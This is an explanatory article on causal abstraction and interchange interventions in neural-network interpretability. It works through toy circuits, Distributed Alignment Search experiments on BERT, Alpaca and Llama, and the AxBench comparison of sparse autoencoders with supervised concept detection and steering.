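# Causal abstraction and the case for testing hypotheses about neural networks rather than extracting features without them

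## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a short, readable algorithm correctly describes the inner workings of a more complicated system. Scientists have applied it to weather patterns and epidemics, but most of the argument about it concerns neural networks. There it is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by the computations inside them. A network is a long chain of arithmetic in which each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers call the lists between input and output hidden vectors. Anyone who has the network's weights can record or overwrite every number in these vectors, but the numbers aren't labeled with meanings, and a single number often helps represent several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input (such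 as a text being in French) that the network represents somewhere in a hidden vector, often as a weighted combination of many of its numbers.

Researchers can extract features with an unsupervised method and then work out what each one stands for. Alternatively, they can guess how the network solves a task, write the guess as an algorithm, and test whether the network's internals behave as the algorithm requires. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their collaborators, mostly at Stanford University, have spent several years building the theory and tools for such tests. They think understanding a network requires a hypothesis of this kind.

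The usual unsupervised tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained on the hidden vectors that the model under study produces at one layer when run on a large body of text. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, an encoder turns each hidden vector into a list of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so that only a few features are active for any one vector. The list of features is usually longer than the hidden vector, because networks are hypothesised to represent more features than they have dimensions. The training objective doesn't refer to any concept, and the features are labelled only afterwards. *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via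 Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2025), for instance, generates a readable description for each feature and checks it on new samples. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a related procedure in which a language model is given examples that activate a feature and then ranks other examples by how strongly they activate it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that a low training loss does not imply interpretability. It adds that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A feature is also distinct from its label. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines the two separately and uses "concept" only for what a natural-language description picks out.

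### Causal models and their abstractions

The theory behind the hypothesis-first approach began outside neural network research, with the study of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Intervening on the model means overriding a rule by fixing a variable at a chosen value, which then affects the variables that depend on it. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, asked when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. One of their examples has 99 voters, in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can air either or both of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote, while the simplified one has only the advertisements, the total for each group and the winner. Airing an advertisement has matching effects in the two models, and so does fixing all 33 votes in a group, since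 that fixes the group's total. Forcing voter 3 alone to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the simplified model, because it does not determine the group's total.

It matters a great deal which interventions have to match. An earlier definition, by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, let the modeller choose them. Beckers and Halpern showed that two unrelated models could then each count as a simplification of the other, if the only "intervention" considered was to do nothing. They tightened the definition in stages, and expected the strictest version, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic notion.

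In a constructive abstraction every high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. For each group there is a translation from the group's values to the values of its high-level variable. Write L for the detailed model, H for the high-level model, i for an intervention on whole groups in L, ω(i) for the matching intervention on H, and τ for the translation of a complete state. The requirement is then

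τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

Intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), a follow-up by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, relaxed this all-or-nothing condition so that a high-level model can fit the detailed one to a degree.

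In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied this framework to neural networks. A network is already a causal model, with its units as variables and its weights and activation functions as the rules. Their method is to state a high-level model, look for groups of units that might correspond to its variables, and test the correspondence by experiment. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) generalised the theory to features spread across overlapping sets of units.

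The experiment in the last step is the interchange intervention, which much of the literature calls activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but sets part of the network to the value it takes on another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two, S1, and then adds the third. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the high-level model, the intervention changes S1 from 3 to 9 and the output from 6 to 12. If some set of hidden units implements S1, then copying their values from the source run into the base run must also change the network's output to 12. One success is weak evidence, but success on all pairs of inputs, for both S1 and the variable that holds the third number, proves the abstraction. This rarely happens with real networks, so the group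 reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

### Why behaviour and probes are not enough

All this is necessary because correct outputs do not show that a network uses the intended algorithm. For the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues built by hand a network that adds three numbers using three hidden units. For an input (x, y, z), the first unit holds x + y, the second x + y + z, and the third z. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs the value of the second unit, which is always the correct sum. But copying the first unit's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6, whereas the two-step algorithm would give 9 + 3 = 12.

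Probing, a popular technique that trains a small model to predict some quantity from hidden vectors, fails on the same network. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, although nothing downstream uses that unit. Probes measure correlation, and a network may compute a quantity, or carry it as a by-product, without using it. Attribution methods, which score how much each part contributes to the output, do measure something causal, but a score doesn't show what the part computes. In another hand-built adder, given 3, 4, 5 and 2, one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. A standard attribution method gives both units a score of 7, which doesn't distinguish their roles.

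Toy networks show only that such failures are possible, so Geiger and colleagues tested a trained network, the early transformer language model BERT. Its task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences are full of quantifiers and negations, and a tree-shaped algorithm that compares them phrase by phrase supplied both the labels and the hypotheses. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network. They sampled 1,000 examples and tried all million ordered pairs as base and source, for each variable and each candidate location. For one variable, the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, probes found the information at nearly every location examined, while interchange interventions picked out only a few.

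The networks matched the algorithm only on subsets of the examples, which were considerably larger for BERT than for the LSTM. Both networks were trained on labelled pairs of phrases for the algorithm's intermediate steps, and without these pairs BERT's accuracy fell to about 54.5%. This training makes it less surprising that BERT represented those steps, but it doesn't explain the difference between BERT and the LSTM, or the difference between the probe and intervention results.

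### A circuit that passes the test

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of exact abstraction that is small enough to check by hand. It uses the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With objects coded as 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair does, and the answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2.

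The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Every unit after the input applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first two units of the first layer compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, so after the ReLU both are 0 if x1 and x2 match, and exactly one is 1 if they don't. The other two units do the same for x3 and x4. If p is the sum of the first two units and q is the sum of the last two, the second layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, and the output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The answer is C = 1 when the output is 0, and C = 0 when it is positive.

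The weight of −0.99 keeps the output positive, at 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, when just one pair matches. With a weight of exactly −1, the output would be 0, and the network could no longer distinguish this case from the others. The journal article has a larger version of the network and writes the weight generally, as −(1 − ε).

The base input is now (1, 1, 0, 1). Its first pair matches and its second does not, so C should be 0. In the source input, (0, 1, 0, 0), only the second pair matches. We copy the values of the two units that correspond to B1 from the source run into the base run.

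| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with B1's units from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98, cut to 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The high-level model gives the same answer, because B1 is set to 0 and B2 is still 0, which makes them equal and C 1. Neither input produces a 1 by itself, so the swap cannot have worked by copying the source's final answer. The second layer depends on the first two units only through their sum, which indicates only whether the pair matched, so all 256 combinations of base and source pass. The same reasoning applies to B2. For their larger version, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1, Geiger and colleagues checked every case by computer, including the 531,441 in which B1 and B2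 come from two different sources.

The abstraction discards information, as it should. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) of the first two units both translate to B1 = 0, and the second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The abstraction also covers only values that the network can reach. No input switches on both of the first two units, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. An experimenter could set both units to 1 and get strange results, but these would not count against the hypothesis.

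Training does not produce such tidy weights. The group trained a network on hierarchical equality and found that no set of hidden units corresponded to B1 or B2. They found the algorithm only after rotating the hidden vector into new coordinates.

### Other methods as special cases

The journal article makes the larger claim that causal abstraction provides a common language for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Geiger and colleagues express each of the field's main methods as a test of a high-level model, often a very small one. For LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, the high-level model needs only an input variable and an output variable, so LIME cannot distinguish between networks that behave alike but work differently. Ablation, in which one deletes part of a hidden vector and observes what breaks, adds a binary variable that records whether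 the deletion has taken place. It can show that a network uses a concept but not how. Steering, which changes hidden vectors during generation to push the output towards a chosen concept, also fits the framework. However, Geiger and colleagues caution that it may move hidden vectors to values that no input would produce, and so may reveal how to control a network without revealing how it reasons.

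A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-describes a hidden vector in new variables. The re-description is exact only if the decoder perfectly undoes the encoder. In practice the reconstruction error is never zero, so SAEs are approximate transformations of the network. Because an SAE has many more features than the vector has numbers, the encoder would never output most combinations of feature values, and changing one feature by hand can easily produce one of these combinations. Even with a perfect SAE, someone would still have to propose which feature corresponds to which variable of which algorithm, and then run the interventions to test that hypothesis.

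The unification provides a way to state the claim that an SAE feature is a variable the network uses, and to test it by the same standard as a claim from any other method. This is useful in a field where one term, activation patching, has covered several different operations. The unification does not show that any particular feature would pass the test, or that features found with supervision are better than features found without it. That comparison is an empirical question, which the group's later benchmark, AxBench, addresses. The theory also sets no limit on how complicated a re-description may be, and a later proof showed that with no limit at all, practically every network implements every algorithm.

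## Finding a hypothesised variable inside a network

To run an interchange intervention, an experimenter has to know which part of the network to overwrite. The designers of the hand-built circuits had given each variable its own units, but in a trained network the experimenter has to search for the right part. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified two problems with earlier searches. Researchers tested groups of neurons one at a time, but even a layer of 16 neurons has 65,535 possible groups, so in larger networks they could test only a hand-picked few and might miss the best one. They also assumed that each variable would have its own neurons, though there was little reason to expect this, since a single neuron often helps represent several things.

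The group's method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), searches for directions in the hidden vector rather than for groups of neurons. It finds them by gradient descent, which makes small repeated corrections and is also used to train neural networks.

### Swapping along a direction

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the hypothesised variable is their sum. The neurons take the values (3, 1) on the base input and (0, 2) on the source input. We want to give the base run the source's sum without changing the difference between the two neurons, which they also represent.

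| Copied from the source | Neurons | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the base run) | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| First neuron | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Both neurons | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| The sum alone | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Copying one neuron gives the wrong sum, and copying both overwrites the difference as well. To swap the sum alone, we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first coordinate is the sum and the second is the difference, each divided by √2. The base is now (2.83, 1.41) and the source is (1.41, −1.41). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1.41, 1.41), and turning the axes back gives (2, 0).

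A correct hypothesis can appear false when it is tested in the wrong coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe a two-neuron network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and counts a positive result as true, which gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run would make the output true if that neuron held the first input. The result is −0.26, which counts as false. Undoing the rotation puts each input in its own coordinate, and copying the first coordinate instead gives 0.08, which counts as true.

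In both examples we knew the right rotation in advance. DAS learns it, as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a position in the text (language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words), and a number k of coordinates for the variable.
2. Run the network on the base and on the source, and multiply the two hidden vectors at that place by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
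4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the rest of the network compute an output.
5. Compare this output with the one that the high-level model gives when the same variable is swapped, and adjust R to bring the two closer.

Writing h_b and h_s for the two hidden vectors, and P for the operation that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new vector is

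h_new = R⁻¹[ P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b ].

The experimenter repeats this over many pairs of inputs, updating only R. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so training cannot add the algorithm to the network and can only find directions along which the network already responds as the hypothesis predicts.

The score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model agree. The chance score depends on the task. If there are two equally common answers, even a worthless rotation will score about 0.5.

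### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to hierarchical equality, the task solved by the circuit worked through earlier. They trained small three-layer networks until the networks made no mistakes, then tested three high-level models. The first computes whether each pair matches. The second computes this only for the left pair and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, so we cannot choose between them from the network's behaviour alone.

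In the first layer, the swaps gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 for the causal model with both equality variables and 0.99 for the model with only the left one. These results are compatible because the second model is part of the first. The model that stores the first object stayed near 0.5 in every layer, which is about chance. For the model with both variables, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest one that preserved the boundaries between neurons gave 0.73.

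The other experiment used BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. The network has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, and a negation reverses the answer. The hypothesis had one variable for the presence of a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. It reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9 of 12, where the nearest neuron-aligned rotation managed 0.51. (The brute-force scores printed for this task repeat those for hierarchical equality digit for digit, probably by mistake.)

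However, a perfect score did not show what the directions represented. Geiger and colleagues trained a further rotation inside the part of the vector that held the entailment variable, and it split that part almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the identity of each word, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The same attempt on the left equality variable of the small networks scored about 0.5, so those networks seemed to represent the relation itself. All these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they show that suitable directions exist, but not how well those directions would work on new inputs.

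### Rival algorithms in Alpaca

DAS still required the experimenter to guess k. With a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, trying every value of k would mean thousands of training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source input. During training the weights move to 0 or 1, so that every coordinate ends up coming entirely from one input or the other.

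Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to answer yes if the amount lies in the range and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly and trained a separate alignment for each, at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the amount onwards.

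| High-level model | Variables to find in the network | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

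The experiment can distinguish these algorithms because they disagree about swaps. Let the base have the range 2 to 6 and the amount 4, and let the source have the range 5 to 9 and the amount 7. Both answers are yes. If the network holds the fact that the amount is above the lower bound, swapping this fact changes nothing, since it is true in both cases, and the answer stays yes. If the network holds the range, the swap puts an amount of 4 against a range of 5 to 9, and the answer becomes no. If it holds the mid-point, the answer also becomes no, because 4 is 3 away from the new mid-point of 7 and the range extends only 2 either side. Each hypothesis had its own chance to find a rotation that produced the outputs it predicted. The two with boundary variables did about as well as Alpaca's own accuracy allows, and the others fell well short. (An IIA can slightly exceed the task accuracy, because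 a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.)

The boundary alignments also transferred to conditions they had not been trained on. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51, where IIA was 0.95. IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the prompt and when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In a version of the model with random weights, the best alignment scored 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and its IIA dropped to 0 in the transfer tests.

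The rejections are less certain than the acceptances. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is missing, since the network may represent it in a way that no rotation isolates. They also searched only tokens that come after the range in the prompt, so they would have missed the range if Alpaca stores it at the tokens that state it and only retrieves it from there.

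### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS in a much fuller study of how Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, answers questions such as which month is six months after August. Geiger is a senior author, and several others work at the interpretability company Goodfire. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on circles, in calendar order. An obvious hypothesis is therefore that Llama starts at August and moves six steps round the circle. The alternative is that it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

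Llama's mistakes are already evidence against the hypothesis that it adds on a circle, where the step from December to January is the same as any other. For months and hours, Llama was right every time the sum stayed within the cycle, as in three months after June. When the sum went past the end of the cycle, accuracy fell to 55% for months and about 61% for hours.

Feucht and colleagues then used DAS to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, all at the last token of the prompt. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, with 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly. The computation happened in layer 18's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Just before the MLP, swapping the starting month worked in 93.4% of test pairs and swapping the number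 to add worked in 97.5%. After it, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and the answer could be swapped instead, with an IIA of 85.2%. For weekdays and hours, all the corresponding figures were 94% or more. For ordinary sums, IIA was 96.6% for the result but only 62% and 64% for the two numbers being added.

These results show where the model combines its inputs but not how, because both hypotheses have a starting month, a number to add and an answer. To decide between them, Feucht and colleagues took the answer part of the hidden vector from a question about months and put it into an ordinary sum. If Llama had moved round a circle of twelve, the vector would not distinguish a total of 9 from a total of 21, since both are September. Instead, the model distinguished the two and completed the sum with the right total, such as 14 for six months after August, in over 60% of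 cases. It never answered with a month. The figure includes cases where the model gave 114 instead of 14, perhaps because questions about months don't require it to represent hundreds. Even where Llama had originally given the wrong month, as with twenty months after October, 63% of interventions produced the correct total, which shows that it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

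The reverse swap also worked. Putting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Across the three cyclic tasks, these swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time. The circle of months does exist, but at the last token it becomes reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has finished the addition.

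Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, explains that the model uses a different kind of circle for the addition. Each circle represents a number by its remainder on division by a particular divisor, and the divisors include 2, 5 and 10. To compute 6 + 8, the model adds the remainders on each circle separately: 0 + 0 = 0 on the circle for 2, 1 + 3 = 4 on the circle for 5, and 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4, on the circle for 10. Together with the results on larger circles, these remainders identify the sum as 14. None of the circles has a period of 7, 12 or 24, the periods one would expect if the model did its arithmetic in weeks, years or days.

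Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. They chose the neurons whose outputs overlapped most with the directions DAS had found for the result of a sum. They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (adding up to 7) | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
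| Months (adding up to 12) | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours (adding up to 24) | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

Some of the evidence is weaker. To change the answer by moving the representation along the number circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make it ten times its natural size, and for some prompts even this failed. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The weekday results were also inconsistent. The swaps into ordinary sums made sense only if Monday counts as 5, whereas steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and the researchers have no good explanation. The study also doesn't cover how the model turns 14 back into February, the step where it makes most of its mistakes. But the main conclusion, that Llama adds first and converts afterwards, rests on the swaps between tasks and the neuron experiments, which agree.

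### What an IIA below 1 leaves unexplained

Alpaca's 0.86 and Llama's 85.2% are high scores, but we can't tell from them what happened in the remaining cases. Part of the shortfall may come from the network's own errors, because a high-level model that always gives the right answer cannot fully match a network that doesn't. Wu and colleagues note that only a model that also predicted the mistakes could reach 1. The hypothesis might also be slightly wrong for every input, or exactly right for some inputs and useless for others, and any of these explanations could produce the same average.

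In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep only the inputs that the network gets right, and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

Their simplest case is a small language model, GPT-2, which they trained to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is C, so a place that holds only C can look like one that holds the answer. If the place holds only C, and A, B and C are each true half the time, a swap fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. This happens with probability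 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.19, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the observed value. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a variable and repeated the procedure. This recovered the whole formula and ruled out the logically equivalent (A or C) and (B or C).

They also examined Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts that list ten people and what each of them did. They hypothesised that the model finds a person by their position in the list. This held for the first three positions and the last one, but not for the others. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features was better at predicting where the hypothesis would hold than one based on the position itself. Swaps within the group it picked out succeeded 98% of the time, against 90% for the position-based classifier. So features found without a hypothesis can help show where a hypothesis fails.

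High scores within a group can be misleading, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues tested directions that were supposed to hold the language spoken in a city and found an IIA of only 14.3%, although it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so directions with no effect would also pass that test. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure of the alignment, which preserves a few broad language groups but does not represent language in general.

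### Making the search cheaper

DAS must train a new rotation for every place it examines. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first compares the effects of simple swaps across all candidate places with the effects the hypothesis predicts, then runs DAS only where the two match best. On a multiple-choice task in Gemma-2-2B, this cut the time from 510 minutes to 25, while IIA fell only from 0.896 to 0.875.

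Writing the algorithm also takes work, and some behaviour is hard to express as an algorithm. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only the high-level model's output after a swap, not its internal workings. Their method therefore requires the researcher to name a variable and predict what swapping it will do, but not to specify a complete algorithm before looking inside the network. To find where a model stores the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the option labels and states that a swap should make the model choose the label at the source's position. The method takes the remaining information from the network's own answers, right or wrong, so it needs no answer key. On MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, it performed about as well as DAS-style training with the same amount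 of data.

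## The case for naming the concept first, and the AxBench comparison

Even Muratore and Mathis's method, which doesn't need a complete algorithm, begins with a researcher naming a variable and predicting what swapping it will do. Geiger, Potts and their collaborators have argued for naming the concept first and then searching the network for it. They give their reasons across papers, talks and posts, most fully in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). Potts wrote this song with one verse against SAEs and another against causal methods, and added long, mostly serious annotations.

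### The argument

The argument starts from the premise behind causal abstraction, that an explanation of a network should predict what happens when someone intervenes on it. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a short talk, ruled out visualisations as well as probes as ways to identify mechanisms. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that deep causal theories lead to new techniques and products. (That post defends interpretability in general and doesn't argue against SAEs.)

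A hypothesis stated in advance can also turn out to be wrong. The hypothesis that Alpaca computes the mid-point of a price range predicted particular outputs, and the swaps often failed to produce them. It is harder to say what would count against an SAE's dictionary. Potts notes in the annotations to his song that even an SAE with no reconstruction error does not have a unique set of features. One common training penalty sums the feature activations, so it is the same whether one feature represents a concept with an activation of 4 or two features share it with activations of 2 each. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, we can't conclude that the network lacks it, so we can only change the settings and train another SAE.

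A label attached to a feature after extraction is a weaker claim than a hypothesis. The label usually comes from texts that activate the feature, so it describes when the feature is active but gives no definite prediction of what changing the feature would do. Anything the SAE's training guarantees about reconstruction doesn't apply to the label, because a language model generates the label as text.

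The last premise is that, for a known concept, a few labelled examples work better and cost less than a large unsupervised dictionary. Potts estimates that retraining Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing. The labelled examples in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost under a cent. The figures are not directly comparable, because Gemma Scope covers a huge number of features. Potts also doubts that SAEs are as unsupervised as their advocates say, because researchers adjust the set-up until the features look right, or choose the training data with particular concepts in mind.

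Experiments can test whether supervision finds known concepts better. Potts grants that researchers can test SAEs causally too. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" represents the bridge, raising its value should make the model write about the bridge.

### What AxBench measured

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), including Geiger and Potts, compared SAEs with supervised methods on concept detection and steering. They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the website Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope's features. Each concept had 144 training examples. In half of them, a language model had worked the concept into its response to an instruction, and the other half were ordinary responses. The test examples for detection included harder negatives, in which a related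 word appears in a different sense, as "bank" in the financial sense might for a concept about rivers.

The measure for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the experimenters altered its hidden vectors. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose whichever of 14 steering strengths scored best on five instructions and reported its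 score on five others.

The simplest supervised method is difference-in-means, which takes the average hidden vector for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The resulting direction can be used to detect the concept, by measuring how far a hidden vector points along it, and to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the hidden vectors.

Wu and colleagues also introduced rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which learns a single direction w for both tasks at once. The detection score of a token with hidden vector h is h · w, or 0 if that is negative. During training, the method changes every hidden vector in the text to

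h_new = h + m w,

where m is the average of the k highest detection scores in that text. Gradient descent then adjusts w to make the model more likely to produce the response that contains the concept, while a penalty pushes the remaining detection scores towards 0. A good w must therefore pick out the tokens where the concept appears and also change what the model writes.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counting as half a win. LoRA finetunes a model by training only a small number of added weights.

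| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
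| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

(The running text of the paper gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means, which don't match its own table.)

The detection results clearly favour supervision, but we learn little about the network from them, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, and used no hidden vectors, scored 0.914. *Position*, the paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, describes a similar result from Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built directly on Gemma-2-9B's hidden vectors. *Position* explains this by noting that a reconstruction of a hidden vector can't contain more information than the vector itself.

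Supervision did not guarantee good steering. Difference-in-means beat SAEs by only 0.07 on a scale that goes up to 2, and most of the other supervised steering methods did worse than SAEs. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily work for producing it. Of the methods that use one direction per concept, only ReFT-r1 came close to finetuning, and its training objective includes steering. ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting on the 2B model but well behind on the 9B model, where prompting scored about 1.07.

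### Bad features or bad labels?

AxBench took its concepts from SAE labels, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. This favours SAEs only if the labels are right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract properties, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. The detection scores support this explanation, since choosing each feature with labelled examples of the concept, instead of by the feature's own label, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often had a feature that detected the concept well, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

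*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for the poor steering results of SAEs in AxBench. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with no such connection to its input produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Choosing features by when they are active, as AxBench did, therefore tends to select features that steer badly.

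Their remedy needs no labelled examples. They project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and take the highest-scoring tokens. They then amplify the feature while the model processes the text "In my experience," and measure how strongly the model predicts those tokens. Keeping only features that scored high on this test gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of the 9B model, against AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. At the later layer this beat ReFT-r1's 0.401 but was still far below prompting.

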